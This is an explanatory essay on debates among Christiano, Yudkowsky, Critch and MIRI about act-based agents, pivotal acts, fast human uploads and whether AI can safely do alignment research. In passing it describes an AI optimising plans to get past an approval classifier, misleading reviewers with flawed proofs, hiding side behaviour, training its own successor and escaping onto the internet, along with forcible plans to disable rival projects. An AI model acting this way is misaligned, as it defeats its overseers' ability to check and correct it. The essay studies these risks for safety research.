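Christiano was defending a family of designs he called act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky. An act-based agent does what it predicts its user would want done now. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano included agents that take the action their user would most approve of, would tell them to take, or would prefer. These predictions all concern short-term preferences. A chess player may want to castle on this move, to win the game and to live a fulfilling life. An act-based agent choosing the player's moves would work from the preference about castling, which already reflects what the player wants from the game.

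Christiano's first comment pointed out that the page's early definition of a genie seemed to cover act-based agents too. Yudkowsky replied that a genie's programmers choose its short-term goals, whereas an act-based agent, as he understood it, would have to predict how the programmers get from their long-term aims to those goals. Christiano concluded that the only difference was whether people supply the objective or the AI predicts the objective they would have supplied. He thought insisting on real orders provided "relatively little safety at a great cost".

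### How to build a pseudo-genie

To make the comparison as close as possible, Christiano described how to convert any genie into an act-based agent, which he called a pseudo-genie.

1. Start with a genie that behaves safely when people are involved, and find every point at which it would consult someone or give them a chance to intervene.
2. At each of these points, have the new system consult a person with only a small probability.
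3. Have it predict what the person would say, and act as if the person had really said it.

Christiano explained the method more fully in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. Without access to the result, the system predicts what a person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. If the coin does come up heads, a person gives a real answer, possibly long after the decision. A system that made a million decisions a day would refer about ten of them to a person.

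Those ten answers give the system something definite to predict, provide training data that a weak predictor needs, and keep the overseers in practice. The rest of the time, the system can act within seconds on the answer it predicts someone would reach after hours of thought. Christiano therefore expected a good predictor to be better in some ways than a real overseer, who may be rushed or upset. He suggested testing this in simple cases by checking whether an AI or a person better predicts what people conclude after long deliberation.

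Christiano objected to the ordinary genie mainly because of the human effort it requires. A person must make every medium- or long-term decision, and to decide well they may need advice from other AI systems, which need human decisions of their own. If each decision requires ten others, one order takes 1,111 human decisions with three rounds of advice and more than a million with six. Christiano argued that the effort can grow exponentially, which is far worse than a fixed increase of, say, a hundredfold.

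A project that wanted only one pivotal act could tolerate this drawback more easily, although a large engineering job would still involve many decisions.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Christiano made two claims about the safety of the pseudo-genie:

- **Weak claim:** it will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction, or if the real genie would have failed catastrophically too.
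- **Strong claim:** if the person behaves sensibly, it will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong", or if the real genie would have failed catastrophically too.

The weak claim is close to a matter of logic, because if every predicted answer matches the real one, the pseudo-genie receives the same instructions as the genie and should do the same things. But no predictor is always accurate, and the weak claim allows that a tiny error could lead to disaster. The strong claim rules that out, since it says only gross errors are dangerous. Christiano needed something like it to show that imperfect prediction is safe enough.

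Christiano set aside one exception, the danger from distant superintelligences that the behaviorist genie was partly meant to avoid. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation might predict the orders of a hostile superintelligence instead of its user's, and those orders would look absurd to anyone outside. Christiano said he would consider himself and Yudkowsky in agreement if Yudkowsky accepted everything else.

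### Ten barrels

Yudkowsky (2015) answered both claims on 31 December. He accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", but he did not expect most genies worth building to predict people reliably at the most critical moments. This follows from the minimality principle, since an AI designed to model people as little as possible will probably be bad at predicting them. The coin is little help, because if one decision in a million is critical, the system has only a one-in-100,000 chance of putting that decision to a person.

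Yudkowsky argued against the strong claim by asking Christiano to imagine ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel too, but that one contains white balls, and the person is appalled that anything could confuse red with white.

The AI's prediction was reasonable given what it had seen. After nine red barrels in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook method for such guesses, puts the probability that the next one is red at (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 91%. To the person, though, the same prediction is obviously and badly wrong. Whether the strong claim is true therefore depends on who judges the prediction. If a good statistician must find it foolish, the claim is false, because the tenth barrel can cause a disaster without any foolish prediction. If only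 the person must find it foolish, the claim may be true, but then even an excellent predictor can make the dangerous kind of error.

An AI that was only 91% sure could ask before opening the tenth barrel. But by the same rule, its doubt would fall to one in 1,000 after 998 red barrels. An AI that asked even when its doubt was that low would have asked about every earlier barrel too, which is what the pseudo-genie was supposed to avoid.

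The contents of the barrels stand for properties that an AI has no reason to correct as it improves itself, which Yudkowsky (2016) described in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably fix the mistake as it gets smarter. An AI that wants paperclips will go on wanting them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Extra intelligence does not by itself give an AI human values, so being smarter may not be enough for the AI to tell where people would draw a line that depends on those values.

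In practice, the barrels might be computers that a Task AGI requests permission to switch off to save electricity. A person approves the first nine requests because those computers hold old accounts. The tenth computer runs an upload, a simulation of a particular person's brain. The AI may know exactly what program the tenth computer runs and still treat it like the other nine, because nothing in the earlier answers showed that this difference matters.

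In a comment under Yudkowsky's page, Christiano said he thought the problem could be avoided by building an AI that defers to human judgement about values and ways of reasoning, instead of building the right ones in from the start. He found deference much more promising, because developers would need similar techniques anyway to make an AI defer to human values. In the upload case, such an AI would have to realise that it was facing a question on which it should defer, and the barrels example is about cases where it might not.

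### Small errors over many rounds

Yudkowsky also worried about errors that are individually minor. Suppose a genie gives its user ten chances to catch a dangerous flaw, and the user has a 60% chance of missing it each time. If the checks are independent, the user misses the flaw at all ten only about 0.6% of the time. A pseudo-genie that predicts the user's most likely response at each check would predict ten misses and go ahead. Each prediction is reasonable, but a real user would almost certainly have caught the flaw.

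Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because people who miss a flaw once tend to keep missing it. He was more concerned about long sequences. A person might say something important in only one round out of 100, so silence is the best prediction for any single round, yet 100 silent rounds would be a catastrophe. He expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would expect the remark by the hundredth round. But a predictor with gaps in its knowledge might not, and there might be no final round, only a slow decline over a million simulated rounds. The person's behaviour could also change, since someone who has already been asked 99 questions may answer the next one differently from someone who hasn't.

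Part of this problem comes from always choosing the most likely answer. Earlier in the thread, Christiano had suggested training a classifier to flag any instruction that had even a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from a person. A system that stopped whenever the classifier flagged an instruction would not ignore that 1% chance just because no objection was more likely. It would also stop often, so it would again need some human effort. Christiano added that the classifier might fail if the AI optimised its plans to get past it, which he thought should never happen. Current training on predicted human approval comes close to doing this, so it does not meet his condition.

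### Mistake or catastrophe?

By this point Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on a good deal. Yudkowsky thought that if a genie could predict its orders reliably and completely, and was known to be able to, turning it into an acceptable pseudo-genie would probably take much less work than building the genie had. He mostly accepted that removing people was then a well-specified problem, provided that "good enough" predictions meant accurate ones rather than ones that were reasonable on past data. He suggested that examining a programmer's brain molecule by molecule might give enough accuracy, though it would involve some mindcrime. Christiano agreed that predictors would make errors, but the two still disagreed about what those errors would lead to.

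Christiano reserved the word "catastrophe" for an AI that intelligently pursues alien goals, and he didn't see why misjudging a person should produce one. An AI that guesses wrong about its user's wishes does something the user dislikes, and the user corrects it. Even a very crude model of people can predict that they will not order their own deaths. In his essay on Arbital, he compared correct behaviour to a point surrounded by a huge crater of behaviour that is good enough. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater asks its user what to do and does not manipulate the answer, which over time leads it to correct behaviour.

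When Christiano asked whether a pseudo-genie would really predict that he would give an order leading to his death, Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" One of the two failures he had in mind was that early genies could make errors no sophisticated person would make. Christiano summarised one version of this worry in a comment under his essay. An AI might conclude from its observations that people always choose whatever best serves their values, but be slightly wrong about what those values are. It would then predict that its users would approve of whatever best served the wrong values, even if this killed them. Christiano called this a "comically bad prediction". He thought the open question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

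Yudkowsky feared that later genies could cause a disaster without any prediction error. An AI that searches hard for a proposal its user would approve may find a fatal one that the user really would approve by mistake. Ryan Carey raised a related objection to the crater example, arguing that an AI that optimises may end up acting far outside the range of ordinary human actions.

Christiano's argument is convincing for errors that leave people able to correct the AI. These include a wrongly painted car and even the loss of the upload, though that would be terrible. The argument is much weaker for decisions that affect whether anyone can correct the AI afterwards, such as permission to build a successor. Christiano thought that people would object to losing control of their machines about as predictably as they would object to dying. That seems right if the AI describes the outcome plainly,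 but less certain if the loss of control is a remote consequence of a technical choice. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle that explodes if a single seal is at the wrong temperature. He thought Christiano did not share his sense that enough seemingly minor flaws add up to "automatic death".

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later Arbital exchange about Yudkowsky's list of open problems. Christiano wanted AIs to learn from human judgements that, for example, large side effects are bad, and he thought that how hard this would be to learn was an empirical question. Yudkowsky doubted that experiments could settle it before the critical stage, because Christiano could expect better predictors to fix any failures in simple systems, and Yudkowsky could object that any successes came from tests too much like the training. He did not oppose trying both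 approaches in parallel.

### Removing people from research by degrees

Christiano said he cared about the pseudo-genie mainly as one step in a larger research plan. If someone could make a safe genie, he said, there would be "a relatively clear research path to removing the human involvement". *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a later retrospective, describes his alignment work as built partly on the idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve of.

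Such a path would be very valuable for alignment research. Researchers constantly make judgements that they could not write down as rules, such as which problem to try next or whether an argument has a gap. If an AI could predict these judgements, its overseers might at first answer every question themselves, then one in 100, and eventually one in 100,000. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* extends this to oversight. An AI named Arthur might begin by advising its human overseer, Hugh, and end up overseeing its own more powerful successor. If an AI can't predict the judgements that matter, people have to keep making them, and the research can go only as fast as they can follow it.

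Research is also likely to contain many cases like the tenth barrel, because an important new design may differ from everything the overseers have judged before. Even accurate prediction would not be enough, because both of Christiano's claims exclude failures that the real genie would share. If a reviewer would approve a flawed proof, a perfect predictor of that reviewer would approve it too. Christiano accepted that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, who would need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AIs. He thought this might be realistic, because users could get help from other AIs and take a few days to evaluate a decision an AI made in seconds.

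## What a limited AI was for: gaining time for people to solve alignment

Christiano hoped that people could take a few days over a decision an AI made in seconds. The worry on Arbital was that somebody might build a dangerous AGI many years before people had solved alignment. Its pages therefore consider whether each limited design could protect the world in the meantime.

### An oracle without a use

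The provability oracle from Alice and Bob's dialogue fails this test. It looks for a proof of a theorem that people have chosen, and they see only a one or a zero. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* grants that such a machine may be "cognitively containable", meaning that its makers know about every kind of option it has. If nothing can fool the checker, people who see a one can also be certain that the theorem has a proof. But nobody had stated a plan for saving the world with that knowledge.

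Smaller uses are easy to think of. An engineer could write "this chip never multiplies two numbers wrongly" as a formal statement, and the oracle would report whether it has a proof. An alignment researcher couldn't check a thousand AI designs this way, because nobody can write "this AI does what people intend" as a statement in set theory, and anyone who could would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem. Arbital's *Pivotal act* allows that a reader might think of a cleverer use tomorrow, in which case MIRI would make the oracle a high research priority.

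*Relevant limited AI* presents the search for something better as an open problem. Somebody has to find a task that would greatly reduce the danger and that a limited AI could do. The page suggests three kinds of task to look for:

- **A result that is exceptionally easy to describe.** The AI would then be less likely to misunderstand its order, though its makers would still need a trustworthy way to keep its impact low.
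- **Work that suits a known-algorithm AI.** Its makers would not have to keep its goals stable through self-modification, though they would still need a trustworthy design for an AI of this type.
- **A problem with very few possible moves.** People could foresee everything the AI might do, but the problem must still have a valuable answer that they couldn't find without it.

The provability oracle has few possible moves, but nobody knows of an answer it could give that would be that valuable. An easily described result, or work that suits a known-algorithm AI, would help only after somebody had solved another hard problem. The page ends with a heading for additional difficulties, followed only by a note to write up later "all the things that go wrong" when somebody eagerly proposes an AI that just does X.

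### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can check an effect that far ahead, so in practice an act counts as pivotal if it greatly improves humanity's chances of getting through the arrival of AGI.

In 2015–2017, "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI killing everyone, so the "pivotal" events in older discussions may include destroying the world. Researchers found they had no short name for the winning acts, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for events that settle a win or make one much more likely. The current page uses "existential catastrophe" for the disasters.

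The definition is strict because people have a motive to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant proposes a paper on how self-driving lorries will put drivers out of work. The applicant knows that this paper can be finished, but nobody knows whether a paper on controlling a superintelligence can be. To connect the paper to human extinction, the applicant argues that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but so many other things affect growth and hostility that the paper would hardly change the outcome. Similar reasoning could make almost any research look relevant.

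Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are fatal, and the dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. Changing the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be pivotal either, because the dealing would continue as before. Arbital gives no exact threshold but lists some borderline cases, including a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies.

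*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, defends the strict definition against looser uses, but a commenter there thought that searching for a single decisive act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. The commenter challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. The worry is reasonable, because if large changes usually come from many people acting over a long time, researchers who look only for single acts may overlook the kind of change most likely to work. The strict definition is still useful against the paper about lorry drivers.

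### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's main example of a pivotal act uses the behaviorist genie, which knows little about minds but can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology. Its operators order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The genie finds a way to do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty human researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

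In this example the genie does only the engineering, and people do the alignment research. That partly explains how someone could distrust AI to do alignment research and still want a powerful AGI. The uploads might fail, so Arbital does not claim that creating them would save the world. It counts the act as pivotal because the same fifty people would otherwise be racing everyone else at equal speed, without time to check their work.

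At 10,000 times normal speed, one day outside is 10,000 days inside, or about 27 years:

| Time outside | Time for each researcher | Total for all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 57 researcher-years |
| 1 day | 27 years | 1,370 researcher-years |
| 1 week | 192 years | 9,580 researcher-years |
| 6 months | 5,000 years | 250,000 researcher-years |

Arbital stresses that the uploads could do "unrushed serial research". One of them could spend ten years on an idea, discover that it fails, and use what she had learned to start again. A project that employed 1,370 people for one year would also get 1,370 researcher-years, but none of those people would have time to do this.

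The speed would help much less with experiments. If the uploads needed an ordinary computer outside to train an AI for a day, they would wait 27 years for the result. If a colleague outside took a minute to reply, they would wait a week. They would make the fastest progress on problems they could solve by thinking, such as the mathematics that MIRI's staff mostly worked on in 2015. If alignment turned out to need many large experiments, fifty fast researchers would gain far less than the table shows.

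### Would the genie have to model minds?

The example works only if the genie can design the device without breaking its own restriction, and Arbital simply assumes that it can. Much of the job does look like a problem about matter. A scanner has to record where the cells are, how they connect and which chemicals they contain, but recording these things doesn't require understanding them. The genie could test its simulation of a single neuron against a real neuron in a dish, and then do the same with small pieces of tissue.

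Running a whole brain is harder, because simulating every atom would be far too slow and the designer has to leave details out. A detail is safe to omit only if the person would think the same way without it. An error too small to notice in a piece of tissue might leave a researcher confused or depressed after 27 simulated years. The obvious test is to run a whole brain and talk to it. The genie is not allowed to do this, so the operators would have to do it with a volunteer, who might suffer if the genie had made a mistake.

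The genie could copy more detail than it thought necessary and accept a lower speed. It might also prove limits on the error in each small part, but it would then have to show that the errors stay small when billions of cells interact. Whether the task is possible without a detailed theory of minds seems to depend on how well brains tolerate small errors. The makers would also have to keep the genie from seeing its device's output, because a complete scan of a human brain contains far more about a mind than any model they would have approved.

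Arbital also lists a detailed brain scan among its existential catastrophes. The scan is fine enough to show synaptic vesicles, the tiny sacs of chemicals that brain cells use to signal to each other. Someone uses it to work out the algorithms of the cortex and the cerebellum, which quickly leads to a brain-like AI that doesn't share human values.

The same scan could therefore lead to the pivotal act or to the catastrophe, depending on who holds it and what they do with it. The operators would have to keep the data secret until the uploads had solved alignment. They would also have to trust the uploads, who would be in the best position to work out those algorithms and would have decades to try.

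Solving alignment would not be enough either, because a careless group elsewhere could still build an unaligned AGI. The project would also have to persuade other developers to use its solution, build an aligned AI able to protect the world, or stop the other developers.

### MIRI's eight steps

In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI gave a more general account of how a limited AGI might gain time. The post starts with a good long-term outcome and repeatedly asks what would most probably have led to it, so its eight steps run backwards in time:

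1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, for all sentient beings, and brings it about.
2. Before that, there is a stable period in which people gain the knowledge and abilities they need to make such decisions well.
3. Before the stable period can begin, the acute danger from AGI has to end.
4. To end it, somebody uses a technology that reduces the risk.
5. Task-directed AGI systems develop that technology by automating "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks".
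6. For this, developers need a minimal aligned AGI, one with only the capabilities the job requires.
7. The project that builds it has a technological lead and is fit to be trusted with it, and its developers understand in detail how their system solves problems.
8. Earlier still, leading researchers have deliberately chosen approaches to AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI listed "solving the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems" among the things people might do in the stable period. They could therefore postpone aligning a fully autonomous AGI until the danger was over, but they would have to align the limited AGI beforehand, under time pressure and without its help. The plan reduces the amount of alignment research that people must do in a hurry, but it fails if even the reduced amount is too much.

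The project would also need strong security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions. It also expected that developers would need several more years to align most kinds of AGI after building them. A project whose rivals were six months behind, as in Yudkowsky's description of the danger, would not have that much time.

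MIRI presented the eight steps as the most likely route if things turned out well, not as a forecast that they would. It thought that some less likely routes also deserved effort. It aimed its own research at step 8.

The post doesn't name the technology that would end the danger. Candidates include uploading and some means of stopping every other AGI project. The second drew the strongest objections.

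### One project against all the others

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue for such a plan, in which the first group to build a safe AGI would use it to shut down all the other groups by force. It might hack into their computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, run media campaigns against them, or threaten them until they gave up.

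Critch argued that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The project would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent, so other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its members would start to suspect each other of disloyalty. Staff who left would take news of the plan to rival companies, which would fear for their own safety and race harder. If the project built a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them.

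Critch accepted two of the plan's premises, that AGI could cause human extinction and that a careless project would probably cause it eventually if the world let such projects continue. But he denied that the first project to build AGI must therefore stop the others itself. On the way to AGI, the project would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch agreed that humanity should have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers planning to build it.

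One commenter replied that people consider pivotal acts precisely because they don't expect the outsiders to listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another saw a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a project with less of one needs more of the other. At one extreme, someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support. At the other, someone who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Any realistic plan lies somewhere in between.

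Critch's objection applies less directly to the fifty uploads, since creating them would not involve breaking into anybody's computers. Rivals would still have reason to fear a project that could do decades of research in a day. They would have to trust it not to use that research against them, and could not easily check.

### Is there a weak pivotal act?

The dispute would matter much less if a weak AI could perform a pivotal act, because a weak AI could not overpower anyone. In June 2022 Yudkowsky claimed that no AI weak enough to be safe without further precautions could perform an act that prevents other AGIs from destroying the world a year later.

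*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch's second post on the subject, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that people would need an AI to stop all dangerous AI projects. If they could stop the projects by themselves, they could do it now. They can't, because the people running those projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as those who would stop them. Anyone trying to stop them would therefore have to rely on a system that can do things people were not close to working out for themselves. His example of a strong enough act was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

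This argument does not rule out the behaviorist genie, which was meant to do very powerful engineering. Its safety would come from what it does not think about, and its makers would have to maintain that restriction while it worked. The argument is a stronger objection to the hope in *Relevant limited AI* for a task with so few possible moves that people could foresee them all.

The argument is not a proof, though. AlphaFold already exceeds human ability at one task without being dangerous in the way an AGI would be. Nobody has named a pivotal task that a system like that could do, but few people have looked. The argument also assumes that the other projects would resist, but people might persuade them or their governments to agree to stop.

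Critch accepted the claim about weak acts but concluded that if any single actor would need dangerous power to change the world's course, many actors should change it together. His example was an "AI immune system" in which computer networks become much more secure and devices around the world can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices while several governments install them, each in its own territory. He called this a pivotal process and argued that it was safer and more practical than a pivotal act by one institution, though he did not claim that humanity would manage it.

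Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such measures are scary. Other commenters doubted the technology, because a rogue AI could probably hack any system complex enough to recognise it. They also objected that if the pulse had to come from a missile, someone would have to decide whether to fire it into China or Russia based on a detector that might be wrong.

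These replies show that dividing the work among many actors doesn't remove the need for force, but they don't address Critch's point about fear. A measure that several governments adopt openly gives rivals less reason to race than a secret plan inside one company does.

### MIRI turns to international agreements

By then MIRI had largely lost confidence in its own technical work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and in late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". In its January 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI wrote that until recently it had seen much more hope in an alignment-based solution to the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, which would be hard to reach and enforce.

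MIRI gave two reasons for changing its mind. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the new aim as a halt "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

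A commenter on the strategy update thought the technical route was less hopeless than MIRI did, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter noted that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they were using the wrong concepts. A small field's failure is weak evidence that a problem is impossible. But MIRI's change of strategy depended on whether a solution would arrive by a particular date, and the failure is better evidence that it may not.

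MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin with the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that many. Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because better methods would let people build dangerous AI with less computing power.

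Under the draft, states may, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, and a council of member states reviews whether each operation was necessary and proportionate. This is close to what Critch recommended in 2022, since governments would hold the means of destroying hardware and would have to publicly justify using them. It also resembles the monitoring regime that Arbital listed as a borderline case.

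*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026) judges that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. It adds that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. A member could also leave after giving twelve months' notice, though the others could act during that year to keep it from retaining the means to build superintelligence.

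The agreement has the same purpose as the pivotal acts on Arbital. MIRI hopes it will give the world "breathing room", partly for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. But researchers would work at ordinary human speed, so governments would have to maintain the halt for 27 years to give each of them as much time as an upload would get in a day, though far more than fifty people could use those years.

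Yudkowsky and Soares still hoped for better researchers as well as more time. According to a footnote in the 2024 strategy update, both believed humanity should not try to solve alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading, and then leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. This plan is much like the one in the example of the fifty researchers, except that human scientists would have to develop the scanners and simulations without a genie.

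## Why alignment research looked like a worse task than engineering

Another way to get more capable alignment researchers is to use an AI. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what single act could keep the world safe once several groups were able to build AGI. MIRI set up the online discussion, and Soares moderated it. Ngo proposed having an AI "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can".

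Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years, and that one of them would have to use it to end the danger in that time. He replied that Ngo's task would take "extreme levels of alignment", so it would be more sensible to do some other pivotal act first. To solve alignment, the AI would have to "write AI code for us" and "model human psychology in tremendous detail". He hoped that if humanity survived at all, it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he considered a lethally dangerous task too, but less dangerous than solving alignment.

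Ngo asked what made the other two subjects so dangerous, since research seems to involve solving intellectual problems rather than acting on the world. Yudkowsky answered, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." A design for a new AI, for example, has effects once somebody builds it. He thought an intellectual problem was dangerous if solving it required a powerful mind to think about subjects that would make harmful strategies easy to find.

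He didn't set this out as a formal argument, and he asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main point. Combined with the Arbital pages, though, the replies amount to something like this:

1. To do alignment research, an AI has to design AI systems and model people in detail.
2. An AI that can do those things is close to being able to improve itself and manipulate people.
3. People can't reliably tell whether the AI's alignment research is right.
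4. Some other task would be enough to end the immediate danger, and would need less of this thinking.
5. Under the minimality principle, which favours the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking, a project should use its AGI for that other task first.

### Does alignment research need both kinds of thinking?

Alignment research clearly involves designing AI. MIRI (2016) gave an example in an online Q&A that October. Its staff were trying to build a small simulated world inside higher-order logic, a formal language for proofs. A reasoner in that world would have access to the world's source code and would use the same logic to reason about the world and about itself. An AI that helped with this project would be working out how a program can reason about its own code.

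The need for psychology is less clear. In the same session, Soares listed the big open problems MIRI was working on, including how to reason well about unproved mathematical statements and how to reason about the behaviour of a smarter reasoner. An AI could make progress on both without knowing what would persuade a particular researcher.

A task involves psychology when somebody has to specify what people want or explain a result to them. Yudkowsky told Ngo he would be extremely interested in a pivotal act that required only proofs of theorems, provided the AI did not have to explain the theorems to anyone. A project could therefore keep an AI away from psychology by giving it only precisely stated problems. But people would still have to choose the problems and work out what the answers meant for a real AI. Bob pointed out in the dialogue about the provability oracle that this is most of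 the work.

### How close are the dangerous abilities?

An AI that finds a better way to train its makers' next system could use the same method to train a successor of its own without further discoveries, if it had a reason to and access to enough computers. Similarly, an AI that knows how to convince a reviewer that a sound proof is sound has learned a good deal about how to convince her that a flawed proof is sound. An AI that designs a stronger alloy learns very little that would help it train a successor or mislead a reviewer.

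The AI would not necessarily misuse what it knows. When Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with red and blue cars, he accepted that an AI might only ever drive red ones. But if blue cars are fire, he wrote, the makers are "playing with that fire". He was describing how much harm a flaw in the AI's goals could do, without saying how likely such a flaw is.

Engineering ability can be dangerous too, since an AI that can design molecular machines to repair tissue can probably design others to destroy it. The main difference from alignment research is that somebody still has to build the machines, in a laboratory that people can watch, whereas an AI could improve code or persuade a reader without building anything. This difference matters less if the AGI also runs the laboratory, as it would in some of Arbital's examples.

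### Can people check the research?

Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than theorem-proving because people have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor, and added that a scientific AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and often plan experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects.

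He thought theorem-proving might be much safer. If a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, would somehow save the world, he would try to build a "shallow mind" that had memorised a vast number of patterns from other proofs. It might find the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he denied that helping to solve alignment was much like this.

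Alignment research is hard to check because people need to know what a design will *not* do. In a 2018 critique of Christiano's work, Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. His example is an AI that writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and see that it solves cubes, but it is much harder to establish that it isn't also switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals. Similarly, researchers could test whether a proposed training method produces a well-behaved AI in their laboratory and still not know what that AI would do with more power.

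Work in this field has been hard to judge even when it was done by people who were not trying to deceive anyone, as a misaligned AI might. In the 2016 session, MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found some of the early results leading to logical induction unimpressive, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the finished paper important. Soares said that he and Open Philanthropy's advisers did not even agree on what their main disagreements were. Much of the dispute came down to mathematical intuitions that were hard to state precisely.

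But the dispute was mostly about which results mattered. Mathematicians could check whether the theorems were correct, and MIRI often had outsiders do so. The premise is therefore much stronger for claims that some work makes a powerful AI safe than for claims that a proof is valid. An AI limited to claims about whether proofs are valid would be easier to supervise but less useful.

Advanced engineering is also hard to check. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that people could not verify in advance any AGI output powerful enough to save the world, which would apply to molecular machines as well as theories of alignment. Engineering failures do show up earlier, because engineers can make a small sample of a new material and try to break it. A flawed theory of alignment might pass every test on weak AIs and fail only on one strong enough to resist correction.

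### Is there a less dangerous task that would be enough?

The upload example from Arbital, in which an AGI builds the machinery to run fifty human researchers at high speed, falls between the other two tasks:

| Task | Modelling minds | Designing AI | Physical power | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering molecular machinery | Little, if people handle everything that involves people | Little or none | Very high | Engineers can test small parts, but not every effect in the open world |
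| Uploading researchers | Some, to decide which details of a brain matter | Little, though the scans could help someone build a brain-like AI | High | People can talk to the uploads, but may miss slow or subtle damage |
| Alignment research | A great deal for most of the field, less for pure mathematics | A great deal | None until somebody uses the results | People can check proofs, but not easily whether they make a real AI safe |

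Alignment research looks safest only if tasks are judged by physical power, which is probably the first thing most people would consider. Yudkowsky gives more weight to whether a task involves modelling minds and designing AI.

The table compares only danger, but the argument also requires that the engineering be sufficient, which nobody has shown. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his own example, using self-replicating nanosystems to melt the world's GPUs, would require "tons and tons of alignment work" because the machines would have to operate in the open, among countless complications. He had another act in mind that he thought was easier to align, but he didn't name it, so nobody else can judge whether it would work or how much dangerous thinking it would take.

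Yudkowsky would have welcomed an easier task. He agreed that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be meaningfully less dangerous than one that does science or builds nanomachines, but he could not think of any pivotal act it could perform. When Ngo suggested an AI that loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month, Yudkowsky considered such limits sensible precautions, but again asked what people would do with the weakened AI.

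If every engineering task that would suffice needs detailed models of people, the argument gives no reason to prefer engineering to alignment research. Alignment research might then be the least dangerous task available, or no task might be safe enough.

### A ranking of tasks

Yudkowsky replied that a project should do something else *first*. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that he was mostly concerned with what would happen first rather than with what is possible in principle. He thought an AGI as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, could probably produce some outputs without destroying the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. His argument is therefore compatible with an AI doing alignment research someday, perhaps in the stable period that MIRI hoped a limited AGI would bring about.

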